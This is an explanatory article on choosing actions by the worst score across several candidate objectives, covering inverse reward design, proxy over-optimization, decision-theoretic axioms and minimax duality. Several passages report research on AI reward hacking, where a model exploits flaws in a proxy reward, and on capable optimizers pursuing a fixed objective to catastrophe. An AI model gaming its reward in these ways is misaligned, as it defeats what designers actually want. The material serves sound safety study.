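# Worst-case optimization over a set of candidate objectives

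## What does it mean to judge an action by the worst of several objectives?

Worst-case optimization over a set of candidate objectives is a way of choosing actions when nobody can say which of several goals is right. The chooser scores every available action under every candidate goal and takes the action whose lowest score is highest. The more familiar approach is to weight the goals by how likely each is to be right and take the action with the highest weighted average score. Economists and statisticians argued over the two approaches long before anyone applied them to AI. The question has come up again in AI because designers find it hard to write down what they want in a form that a machine can pursue.

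*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives a standard example. An engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a scoring rule and tests it on ground that contains only grass and dirt, where a rule that ignores lava and a rule that penalizes it lead to the same driving. Later, the robot meets lava on the straight route to its target. That route is best under the rule that ignores lava but ruinous under the rule that penalizes it, and the tests don't show which rule Alice meant. A robot that maximizes the rule she wrote, which ignores lava, drives straight in, while a robot that has to do tolerably under both rules goes around.

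Alice was not careless. Regan and Boutilier (2012) point out in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* that people find it extremely hard to turn likes and dislikes into exact numbers, and that a full specification requires a number for every action in every situation. People also tend to confuse how good a situation is in itself with how useful it is for reaching other good situations.

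### Utility, reward and policy

A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Preferences between gambles determine the relative distances between the numbers. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose she is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1, Bangkok gets 3/4, which is the ticket's expected utility (the utility of each prize times its probability, added up). Giving Amsterdam 1, Bangkok 4 and Cardiff 5 would describe her preferences equally well, because the zero point and the unit are free choices.

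Many systems act repeatedly, and each action changes what they can do next. The usual model for this is the Markov decision process. It has states, actions, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. It also has a reward, a number that the system collects at each step. A policy is a rule for choosing an action, possibly at random, in each situation. As in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), the value of a policy is its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. At a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. We can compare policies by this value, as we compare single choices by expected utility.

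A policy's value can also be computed from its visit frequencies, which count how often it takes each action in each state, discounted over time. The value is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. Since the frequencies do not depend on the reward, the same set can score the policy under any number of candidate rewards.

### Why one wrong objective is dangerous

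Alice's simplest option would be to pick the most likely candidate and have the robot maximize it. She would then be using a proxy reward, an imperfect reward that a designer writes down or a system learns, in place of the true one. A proxy can look excellent and still fail badly when a system optimizes it hard.

A numerical example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a text generator with three possible answers. It produces each of the first two 49 percent of the time and the third 2 percent of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy, which mixes true acceptability with a spurious feature, scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. On the generator's normal output, the proxy tracks true acceptability well, with a correlation of about 0.88. But it gives its highest score to the third answer, which is the least acceptable. Fully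 optimizing for the proxy therefore lowers the generator's average true acceptability from 0.74 to 0.4.

Using the same numbers, suppose the system optimizes only partially, by drawing several answers and returning the one with the highest proxy score. The average proxy score keeps rising as the number of draws increases, but true acceptability does not. With four draws, acceptability rises from 0.74 to 0.84, because the system now usually finds the first answer. It then falls to 0.73 with twenty draws and 0.47 with a hundred, because the rare bad answer is drawn more often and is returned whenever it appears.

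This is over-optimization, which means training past the point where true quality starts to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, cautions that an imperfect proxy does not necessarily cause it. If a proxy adds the same constant to every true score, it still ranks actions correctly, so no amount of optimization does harm. Errors are dangerous when they favour the actions the optimizer moves towards.

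This pattern is well documented in language models. In 2023, Gao and colleagues published experiments on reward models, which are networks trained on human judgements to score a language model's answers. As training moved the language model away from its starting point, true reward at first rose with the square root of the distance, then stalled or fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) builds on these experiments and examines how far a model can usefully move with a given amount of data. In its theoretical model, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted distance from the starting point. Increasing K beyond about log M adds no further gain and risks a large loss. Read literally, the formula means that once data is the limit, doubling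 the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The paper's experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, fitted the curve closely, although they used a large reward model in place of human judges.

How bad the result gets depends on how capable the optimizer is. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, compare two humanoid robots. One follows a random policy, so it falls over and lies there. The other is superintelligent and maximizes a random reward function, so it rearranges the world into something nobody would want. They prove that, under certain conditions, almost any fixed objective that scores outcomes leads a capable enough agent to catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what she wants. The result depends heavily on these conditions.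 In the settings they have in mind, nearly all outcomes that such an optimizer might bring about are close to worthless, while clumsy or random behaviour leaves things roughly as they were. They also grant that most known cases of reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the objective) have been benign, and that designers could usually repair the objective afterwards.

Keeping more than one candidate reward offers some protection against a flawed one. In the three-answer example, a second candidate that lacks the spurious feature might score the answers 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The lower of the two scores is then 0.62 for the first answer, 0.48 for the second and 0.4 for the third, so the worst-case rule picks the first. Averaging the two candidates would also pick the first, unless the flawed one carried more than 96 percent of the weight. Any argument for using the worst case instead of the average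 therefore has to rest on situations where the two rules disagree.

### Averaging, maximin and minimax regret

Call each utility or reward function that might be right a candidate objective, and the collection that the system must take into account the admissible set. Write uᵢ(π) for the expected value that policy π gets under candidate i, and wᵢ for the weight on that candidate. Three rules for choosing a policy recur throughout the literature:

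- Averaging takes the policy with the largest w₁u₁(π) + w₂u₂(π) + … + wₙuₙ(π).
- Maximin takes the policy with the largest minᵢ uᵢ(π), which is its worst-case value.
- Minimax regret takes the policy with the smallest maxᵢ [uᵢ* − uᵢ(π)], where uᵢ* is the best value that any policy could get under candidate i. The quantity in brackets is the regret.

A small invented case shows all three at work. There are three candidates, three plans and the option of doing nothing.

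| | u₁ (weight 0.6) | u₂ (weight 0.3) | u₃ (weight 0.1) | Weighted average | Worst-case value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 12 | 9 | −10 | 8.9 | −10 | 14 |
| Plan B | 9 | 6 | 3 | 7.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Plan C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Averaging picks A, maximin picks C and minimax regret picks B.

Plan A has the highest average score because u₃, the candidate objective on which it does very badly, has a weight of only 0.1. If the designer had set that weight to 0.2 and kept the other two in the same proportion, plan B would have had the highest average. A designer who doesn't know which candidate is right will have trouble justifying 0.1 over 0.2.

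Maximin needs no weights, but it can accept a large loss under one objective for a small gain in the worst case. It prefers plan C to B even though C scores only one point higher under u₃ and 5 points lower under u₁. Regan and Boutilier regard maximin as the more conservative rule because it optimizes against the least favourable reward, however much the policy gives up under the others.

A plan's regret is the gap between its score and the best available score. Under u₁ the best available score is 12, so B's regret is 3 and C's is 8. Under u₃ the best is 4, and B's regret is only 1. Regan and Boutilier trace the rule to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it. They stress the guarantee it provides, which here is that no alternative would have beaten B by more than 3 points, whichever candidate is right.

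Some rules fall between the average and the worst case, such as conditional value at risk, which takes the mean over the worst given fraction of the possibilities. Both the average and the worst case compare scores across candidate objectives, so shifting one objective's zero point can change which action maximin picks.

### Two ways to do well under every candidate

People who want a system to "act well under all the objectives" may have something less demanding in mind than the highest possible minimum. One version asks it to beat a default policy π₀ on every candidate:

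uᵢ(π) > uᵢ(π₀) for every i.

If the default is to do nothing, B and C pass, and A fails because it scores −10 under u₃. The answer depends heavily on the default. If plan C is already in use, no plan passes, since B falls one point short under u₃ and A falls much further short. An organization with a decent existing policy may therefore find that no alternative improves on it under every objective.

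Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build a training method around a default of this kind, a reference policy that people already find acceptable. They define reward hacking as a policy trained on the proxy earning less true reward than the reference policy. The three-answer example meets this definition, since the trained policy earns 0.4 and the reference policy earns 0.74. Their admissible set contains every reward that has a chosen correlation r with the proxy, measured on the situations that the reference policy visits. For any policy that visits only those situations, they prove that its improvement over the reference policy is at least r times its proxy reward (scaled so that the reference policy earns zero), minus a penalty for moving its visit frequencies away from the reference policy's. This lower bound is exactly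 zero for the reference policy itself, so a policy with the highest possible bound cannot do worse than the reference policy. The bound is guaranteed only if the true reward belongs to the set.

The other version sets a level τ and asks the system to reach it on every candidate:

uᵢ(π) ≥ τ for every i.

At τ = 3, plans B and C both qualify, and the designer can choose between them on other grounds, such as B's higher average. At τ = 4 only C qualifies, and at τ = 5 no plan does. Raising τ as far as possible while some policy still qualifies is equivalent to maximin. Grand-Clément writes the problem this way, as finding the largest t for which some policy scores at least t under every candidate.

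### Three kinds of uncertainty

So far, each column of the table has stood for a guess about one designer's objective. The same numbers could describe quite different situations, and the case for caution depends on which situation they describe.

Suppose first that the columns are three kinds of weather, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that all the scores come from a single known utility function. The uncertainty is then about the world. Expected utility theory recommends plan A, even though one of its possible results is a terrible −10. Utilities are derived from choices between gambles, so the −10 already reflects how terrible that result is. Someone who would still refuse A has either written down the wrong numbers or rejects expected utility theory.

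Now let the columns again be guesses about what Alice wants. There is one true objective, and someone can get evidence about it by asking her. If she rules out u₃, the worst-case values of A, B and C become 9, 6 and 4, and maximin switches from C, the most cautious plan, to A, the boldest. A single answer can therefore be very useful to a worst-case agent. One can argue that what Alice wants is another fact about the world, and that the system should average over it as it would over the weather. This argument is persuasive when the weights rest on evidence, but much less so when they are invented, as they often are.

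The columns might also represent three people who want different things, or three moral theories. Asking questions won't rule out any column in either case. The EA Forum's *Normative uncertainty* describes normative uncertainty, the philosophers' term for the case of moral theories, as uncertainty about how to act when one is not certain of any single normative theory. Someone who thinks one of the theories is correct can still treat the weights as degrees of belief, although no experiment will ever update them. With three people, the weights are instead something like vote shares. Plan A then imposes a heavy loss on one person for the benefit of the others, so maximin looks more like a principle of fairness than a form of caution.

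Judging an action by its lowest score also assumes that the scores can be compared. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a utility function doesn't provide a way to compare one person with another, so a 4 for one and a 4 for another need not be equally good. Someone has to supply a common scale before "the worst-off" means anything. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that scores are the right basis at all. They argue that current methods pool many people's preferences and overlook how contested and varied human values are. They would rather have the people affected agree on norms for each system's role.

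In practice these cases occur together. When several reward models score an answer differently, it may be because they were trained on too few comparisons or because the human raters disagreed. Collecting more comparisons helps only with the first cause.

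## Which theories of rational choice support the worst-case rule?

The first defences of the worst-case rule concerned people who knew their goal but not the state of the world. The statistician Abraham Wald wrote in 1950 that the rule seems reasonable when an experimenter has no probability distribution over the possible states, or does not know what it is (quoted in Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986, *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*). Economists disagreed about whether anyone is ever in that position. Frank Knight distinguished in 1921 between risk, where people can work out the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they cannot (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011, *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*). Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices satisfy a few plausible axioms behaves as if she had a probability for every event and maximized expected utility. An opponent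 of Savage therefore needed a sensible pattern of choices that no probabilities could explain, and Daniel Ellsberg proposed one in 1961.

### Ellsberg's urns

Urn A contains 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B also contains 100 balls, each black or red, but the chooser doesn't know how many are black. Someone will draw one ball from each urn, and a correct bet on a ball's colour pays $100. People commonly don't mind which colour they bet on, but would rather bet on urn A than on urn B.

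No single probability fits these choices. If p is the chance of black from urn B, preferring to bet on black from urn A means p is below 1/2. Preferring to bet on red from urn A means 1 − p is below 1/2, so p is above 1/2.

A range of probabilities fits these preferences. Suppose the chooser takes seriously every composition of urn B from 30 to 70 black balls, and that $100 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0. Either bet on urn A has an expected utility of 0.5. Either bet on urn B has an expected utility between 0.3 and 0.7, so someone who judges each bet by its lowest expected utility values both at 0.3 and prefers to bet on urn A. The figures 30 and 70 are invented, but any range centred on 50 gives the same preferences.

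*The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) uses another of Ellsberg's examples, which shows the conflict with Savage more clearly. An urn holds 120 balls. Forty are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather win 10 on black than on red, yet they would rather win 10 on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow". The second choice is the first with a prize for yellow added to both bets. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, a payoff that two options share cannot affect the choice between them. It can under the worst-case rule, because adding yellow makes the chance of winning known for the red bet and uncertain for the black one. Black alone scores 3.3 and red alone scores 0, because there may be no red balls. With yellow added, the black bet still scores 3.3, because there may be no yellow balls, but the red bet scores 6.7,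 because 80 of the 120 balls are red or yellow.

### The axiom that maximin gives up

Gilboa and Schmeidler, whose article appeared in a journal in 1989, worked out which conditions on a person's choices amount to choosing in this way. Their options are acts. An act specifies, for each state of the world, a lottery over outcomes, and a constant act gives the same lottery in every state. The conditions, in words, are:

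- The chooser can compare any two acts, and her comparisons are transitive.
- If she prefers f to g and g to h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture is worse (continuity).
- If f is at least as good as g in every state, it is at least as good overall (monotonicity).
- She prefers f to g exactly when she prefers a mixture of f with a constant act to the same mixture of g with that act (certainty-independence).
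- If she is indifferent between f and g, she likes any mixture of them at least as much as either one (uncertainty aversion).

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that choices meet these conditions if and only if there are a utility function u and a closed, convex set C of probability distributions such that she ranks acts by

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)],

the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives. (Convex means that the set contains every weighted average of its members.) The utility function is unique apart from its zero point and unit. If the chooser isn't indifferent between everything, the set is unique too.

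Standard expected utility theory uses a stronger axiom, full independence, in place of certainty-independence. It requires that mixing f and g with any third act, constant or not, leave their order unchanged. The worst-case rule drops this axiom, and restoring it reduces the set C to a single distribution. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) makes the same comparison between the two axiom systems.

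The worst-case rule can violate the independence axiom, as an example with urn B, which has 30 to 70 black balls, shows. The chooser prefers a ticket with a known 40 percent chance of $100, worth 0.4, to a bet on black from urn B, worth 0.3. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether she gets the option she picked or a bet on red from urn B. The ticket combined with the bet on red has a worst-case value of 0.35. Black combined with red is worth 0.5, because her chance of winning is even regardless of the mix of balls, so she switches to black. If the coin's other side had given her nothing, which is a constant act, the values would have been 0.2 and 0.15, and she would still have chosen the ticket.

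The weaker axiom permits hedging. An expected-utility maximizer who is indifferent between two options never strictly prefers to toss a coin between them, but a worst-case chooser may, because each option does well where the other does badly. Gilboa and Schmeidler object to full independence because it ignores hedging. They also think people can picture a mixture with a constant more easily than a mixture with an arbitrary act, and are less likely to reverse their preferences over it. The same kind of reversal can make a worst-case chooser want to change her plan after the coin has landed.

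How far this takes her from expected utility depends on the stakes. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) finds that violations of independence cause substantial departures only when they involve large-stakes acts. In the urn example, tossing a coin for the colour is worth 0.2 more than betting on either colour. If the prize had a utility of 1,000, the difference would be 200. Designers who adopt the rule because they fear a catastrophe are therefore using it where it differs most from averaging.

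Even certainty-independence may be too strong, because a mixture of an act with a constant has almost no ambiguity when the act is only a small part of it. For this reason, according to *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* (2023), Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini proposed a weaker axiom in 2006. It requires the ranking of such mixtures to stay the same when their shared constant changes, but only if the proportions stay fixed. Their axioms allow a wider family of rules that includes Gilboa and Schmeidler's.

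Minimax regret needs a separate defence, since Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem covers only the worst-case value. Its weakness is that adding an option can change which of the existing options it selects. In the earlier table of plans, it selected B. Adding a plan D that scores −10, −10 and 20 under the three candidates raises B's largest regret to 17 but C's to only 16, so minimax regret then selects C, although nobody would choose D itself. Maximin selects C with or without D.

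### From sets of probabilities to sets of utilities

The uncertainty so far has been about urns, but a designer with several candidate objectives is uncertain about utility. The formula can be adapted by fixing the probabilities and taking the minimum expected utility over a set of utility functions, though the axioms that justify the original version may not justify this one.

Maccheroni (2002), in *Maxmin under risk*, gives axioms for this version. He starts with someone who can rank all lotteries over a set of outcomes, whose ranking is continuous, and who likes a mixture of two equally good lotteries at least as much as either. With one further condition on independence, there is a set U of utility functions such that she ranks each lottery p by

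V(p) = min over u in U of E_p[u].

A policy produces a lottery over outcomes, so the worst-case rule is maximin over candidate objectives. Maccheroni describes a conservative person who is unsure how to value the outcomes, considers many valuations and judges each lottery by its lowest valuation.

The two kinds of set differ on the further condition. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, a constant act has the same value whichever distribution is right, so mixing it into two acts in the same proportion doesn't change which one the rule prefers. With a set of utilities, a certain outcome can have a different value under each one. Suppose plan F scores 8 and 2 under two candidates and plan G scores 3 under both, so that maximin prefers G. If each plan is mixed half and half with a certain outcome that scores 0 under the first candidate and 10 under the second, F scores 4 and 6, G scores 1.5 and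 6.5, and maximin prefers F.

Maccheroni therefore requires independence only for mixtures with the best possible outcome. This weaker form of independence holds, for example, if every candidate gives that outcome the same score. The two driving rules in Alice's case could meet the requirement because a quick route entirely over dirt is ideal under both, but three people who want different things generally could not.

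### Keeping the set without taking the minimum

Another way to arrive at a set of utilities is to keep full independence and drop the assumption that a person can compare everything. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, assume all the other standard axioms, together with a technical condition on the space of prizes (it must be a compact metric space). They prove that there is then a set of utility functions such that

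p is at least as good as q exactly when E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in the set.

The set is unique in a well-defined sense. This theorem supports keeping several objectives, but not judging a plan by its lowest score among them. In the earlier table, plan B beats C under two candidates and loses under the third, so the theorem does not rank them. Maximin ranks C first, which requires a separate argument.

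*Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Gilboa, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Schmeidler, 2010) offers an argument for the worst-case rule over sets of probabilities. It calls a preference objectively rational if every distribution in the set supports it, and subjectively rational if it follows from comparing minimum expected utilities over the same set. The paper links the two by assuming that when the chooser cannot compare an uncertain act with a constant one, which has the same outcome in every state, she takes the constant one.

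*Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2015) does something similar for sets of utilities over money. It starts from an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky in which 80 percent of 95 people preferred $3,000 for sure to an 80 percent chance of $4,000. More than half made that choice but also preferred a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000. The second pair of gambles divides each chance of winning in the first pair by four, so under full independence nobody should switch.

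Their key axiom, negative certainty independence, allows this switch but forbids the opposite one. If someone prefers a gamble to a sure sum, she must still prefer it after both are mixed with the same third lottery. Together with a complete and transitive ranking, continuity and a preference for more money over less, the axiom yields a set W of increasing utility functions and the rule

V(p) = lowest certainty equivalent of p under any v in W.

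A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure sum that is exactly as good as the gamble. (Formally V(p) is an infimum, the limit that the certainty equivalents never go below.) Two utility functions from the paper, u₁(x) = −exp(−0.0002x) and u₂(x) = x^0.8, are enough to reproduce the experiment:

| Option | Certainty equivalent under u₁ | Certainty equivalent under u₂ | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for sure | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
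| 80% chance of $4,000 | $2,904 | $3,026 | $2,904 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | $598 | $530 | $530 |
| 20% chance of $4,000 | $583 | $535 | $535 |

The cautious chooser takes the sure $3,000 in the first pair and the chance of $4,000 in the second. Different utility functions give the lowest value in different rows. If u₁ always gave the lowest value, she would maximize expected utility with that function.

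Certainty equivalents also express the values of both functions in dollars, so a sure sum has the same value under each. Maccheroni's rule lacks this feature, and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues point out that his rule cannot explain the attraction of certainty. They also prove that an incomplete preference of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's kind has exactly one cautious completion (a full ranking that keeps every comparison already made and otherwise favours the sure sum). This completion ranks each option by its lowest certainty equivalent over the same set of utilities. They cite Riella (2013), who constructs a cautious completion from a set of distributions and a set of utilities together.

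This theory is of limited use to an AI designer because it assumes "increasing utility functions", so all the candidates rank more money above less and differ only in their attitudes to risk. Alice's two candidates differ on whether driving through lava is bad. Applying the theory to her problem would require some good that all the candidates rank in the same way, to take the place of money. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) shows that one can state a more general maximin rule over whole preferences, with Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule as the special case in which all the preferences share one utility function. But the theorems that justify a particular minimum rely on restricting what the set may contain. Maccheroni's theorem is the closest to a designer's problem, and it applies only if her choices satisfy his condition on the best outcome.

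### Options that are best under some candidate

Statisticians and philosophers who work with imprecise probabilities (sets of distributions in place of a single one) call Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule Gamma-maximin, where Gamma is the set. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares it with several rivals. Maximality, the most permissive of the rivals relevant here, rejects an option only if some single alternative beats it under every distribution. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter test, E-admissibility, which allows any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. "Admissible" here describes options, not candidate objectives. Levi's test also applies directly to utilities, and *Coherent choice functions under uncertainty* states it for a convex set of probabilities combined with a convex set of utilities.

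If the set contains only the three original candidates, plans A and C from the earlier table are E-admissible, because A is best under u₁ and u₂ and C is best under u₃. B is never best, so it is not E-admissible, but it is maximal because neither A nor C beats it under all three. If the set also contains weighted averages of the candidates, as in Levi's version, B becomes E-admissible. For example, with half the weight on each of u₁ and u₃, A scores 1, B scores 6 and C scores 4. Maximin selects C with or without the averages, because an average of several scores is never below the lowest of them.

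Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003) note that all three rules reject an option if another has higher expected utility under every distribution, and that all three reduce to ordinary expected utility when the set has one member. Only E-admissibility goes beyond comparing options two at a time, and it can disagree sharply with maximin as a result. Suppose a system is booking dinner for a guest who wants either Thai or Italian food, and it cannot find out which. The right restaurant scores 10, the wrong one scores 0, and a mediocre buffet scores 4 either way. Maximin selects the buffet. E-admissibility rules it out, because under any weights on the two possibilities at least one of the restaurants averages 5 or more. If the system may toss a coin to choose the restaurant, maximin selects the toss, which has an expected score of 5 whichever food the guest wants, and the two rules no longer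 conflict.

E-admissibility respects full independence, since mixing the same thing into every option doesn't change which one is best under a given candidate objective. But it often allows several options. With A, B and C all allowed, a designer still has to decide whether the system should be bold or cautious.

### Is aversion to ambiguity a norm or a habit?

Many people make Ellsberg's choices, but that doesn't make the choices rational. In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue that these choices are a mistake. In the 2008 draft, they use Gilboa and Schmeidler's own test of rationality, which counts a choice as rational if the person would not regret it after someone explained it to her without giving new information. People who judge an event less likely than one of its special cases fail this test, because they are embarrassed once they see the error.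 Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people who make Ellsberg's choices should also be embarrassed once they see what those choices can commit them to over time, such as acting on irrelevant sunk costs or avoiding information.

They also object to calling a set of distributions a belief. In ordinary economic models, beliefs change only when new facts arrive. They argue that in models of ambiguity, either something besides the facts changes the set, or the chooser can foresee that she will abandon her plans.

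Gilboa and Marinacci defend the other side with the case of John and Lisa, two 70-year-old smokers who look up their risk of heart disease over the next ten years. Five medical calculators give John figures between 25 and 53 percent and Lisa figures between 11 and 27 percent. The couple may accept from Savage's axioms that they should each use a single probability, but the axioms don't determine which one. Gilboa and Marinacci argue that if there were good reasons to choose 25 percent, other people should accept that figure too. Without such reasons, they ask, why is it rational to base a weighty decision on an arbitrary number instead of admitting "I don't know"? In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein concede part of this argument, agreeing that Bayesian methods do not explain what makes beliefs reasonable.

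The heart-disease argument is a persuasive defence of keeping a range of probabilities, and a designer with invented weights on her candidate objectives is in much the same position as John. It gives weaker support for judging options by their minimum. Someone who admits that she doesn't know the probability could stop at unanimity or use Levi's test. Al-Najjar and Weinstein explicitly exclude minimax regret and theories of incomplete preference from their criticism. An axiomatic proof doesn't justify using the minimum either. Klaus Nehring, in his reply to their essay, describes such a theorem as a compact restatement of a class of behaviour, not an explanation of it. Gilboa and Schmeidler's proof shows what uncertainty aversion amounts to once someone accepts it, but the designer still needs a reason to accept it.

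Al-Najjar and Weinstein themselves describe one situation that provides such a reason. In their view, people make Ellsberg's choices out of a habit from everyday life, where whoever offers a bet may have fixed the odds. Aversion to ambiguity is a rational strategic response to an opponent who can do that, and is a mistake only when nobody can tamper with the urn. Optimizing hard for a wrong objective can have an effect similar to facing such an opponent. In the three-answer example, the proxy's error was fixed in advance, but a longer search was more likely to find it.

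## Is a worst-case agent just maximizing some other utility function?

Following the worst-case rule is like playing against an opponent who sees the agent's policy and then picks the candidate objective under which it scores lowest. If the agent may randomize and the opponent may pick any weighted average of the candidates, the agent would do no better by choosing its policy after the opponent's pick. A maximin policy is therefore also optimal for one particular weighted average. In any single decision problem, the worst-case rule thus amounts to averaging with unusual weights, but those weights change from one problem to the next.

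### From the worst case to a single average

Write V(π, r) for the value of policy π under reward r. Grand-Clément proves that, if the designer knows how actions lead to states and the set of rewards is convex and compact (closed and bounded),

max over π of min over r of V(π, r) = min over r of max over π of V(π, r).

The argument has four steps:

1. Because a policy's value is a sum of visit frequencies times rewards, V is linear in the reward when the policy is fixed, and linear in the visit frequencies when the reward is fixed.
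2. The achievable visit frequencies form a convex, compact set, because an agent can blend the frequencies of two policies by randomizing.
3. A finite list of candidates is not convex, but adding all their weighted averages makes it so. This leaves every policy's worst-case value unchanged, since an average of several scores is never below the lowest.
4. The minimax theorem covers functions that are linear in each of two variables. If both variables range over convex, compact sets, the order of the maximum and the minimum makes no difference.

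Let v be the common value of the two sides, π* a maximin policy, and r* a reward that attains the minimum on the right. π* gets at least v under every reward in the set, so it gets at least v under r*. No policy gets more than v under r*, so π* is optimal for r*. The weights that produce r* are the least favourable weights, those under which the best achievable weighted average is lowest.

In the earlier table of plans, maximin picks C, which scores 4 under every candidate. With all the weight on u₃, the best achievable average is C's 4, which equals the maximin value, so these weights are least favourable. Other weights work too, since moving up to a sixth of the weight from u₃ to u₁ still leaves no plan with an average above 4. No plan in the table scores lower under another candidate than it does under u₃, so the worst-case agent ranks the plans exactly as u₃ does. It therefore acts as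 if u₃ were certain, although the designer gave u₃ a probability of 0.1.

The earlier dinner booking shows why the agent must be able to randomize. The maximin choice is a coin toss between the two restaurants, which is optimal under the least favourable weights, one half on each kind of food. If the agent can't toss a coin, the maximin choice is the buffet, which is not optimal under any weights.

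The example also shows that the converse is false, since a choice can maximize the weighted average without being best in the worst case. With even weights, Thai, Italian and the coin toss all average 5. A system that maximizes this average could book Thai every time, and would then score 0 whenever the guest wanted Italian.

Step 3 also tacitly assumes that the agent learns nothing about the reward while it acts. Grand-Clément considers two actions, one that earns 1 at every step and one that earns 0, where the agent doesn't know which is which. At a discount factor of 0.9, tossing a coin at each step has an expected return of 5. An agent that sees its rewards can try one action at random and then keep using whichever earns 1, for an expected return of 9.5. But if the set also contains the average of the two reward functions, under which both actions always earn 0.5, no policy can guarantee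 more than 5. Adding averages to the set is therefore harmless only when the agent gets no feedback.

### A new option moves the weights

Suppose someone adds a plan E, which scores 3, 8 and 9. Neither B nor E has a better worst case than C, but a coin toss between them does.

| | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Worst-case value | Average of u₁ and u₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan B | 9 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Plan C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
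| Plan E | 3 | 8 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Half B, half E | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The worst-case agent now tosses the coin. The least favourable weights are now one half on u₁ and one half on u₃, and they are unique. If the designer had fixed these weights in advance, the system would have picked B from the original table, where maximin picks C. If she had put all the weight on u₃, the system would now pick E instead of tossing the coin.

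No other utility function would reproduce both choices either. An expected-utility maximizer tosses a coin between B and E only if each is at least as good as every other option, including C. But in the original table, the worst-case agent strictly preferred C to B.

One can still say that the agent always maximizes the same function, the lowest of its scores. But that function applies to whole policies, and it isn't the expected value of any score assigned to outcomes, as it normally would be for an agent maximizing a utility function.

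Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study the same question for the full ranking of policies. They prove that if a single reward can reproduce a ranking built from several rewards, then some weighted sum of those rewards can do it. For maximin, they conclude that no single reward works unless one candidate gives every policy its lowest score, as u₃ does in the original table. (Strictly, candidates that already rank all policies alike are another exception.)

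They compare their theorem to one that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that each member of a group, and the group as a whole, maximizes expected utility. He showed that if the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. Anyone who wants a system to maximize expected utility and care only about the candidate objectives must therefore average them with some set of weights.

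Duality supplies a reward that the right policy maximizes, but Skalse and Abate argue that training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. For example, training on the average in the last column of the table could end with plan B, which has a full score of 6 but a worst-case value of only 3. The designer would also have to solve the worst-case problem first to know the weights.

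### Efficient policies and wasteful ones

One policy dominates another if it scores at least as well under every candidate and better under at least one. A policy is efficient, or Pareto optimal, if no other policy dominates it. Grand-Clément proves a weaker guarantee for maximin policies. No other policy can score higher than a maximin policy under every candidate, because it would then have a higher minimum.

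Some maximin policies are still wasteful. Grand-Clément's example uses two models of how the world responds to actions instead of two rewards. One policy scores 1 and 1, and another scores 1 and 2. Both have the highest possible worst-case value, so a worst-case agent could choose either, although the second is plainly better. A third policy scores 0.5 and 4. No policy dominates it, yet a worst-case agent will never choose it. The same is true of plans A and B in the original table.

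A worst-case agent can easily avoid choosing a dominated policy by picking, among the tied maximin policies, the one with the largest sum of scores. Any policy that dominated this one would have at least as high a minimum and a larger sum, so the agent would have picked it instead.

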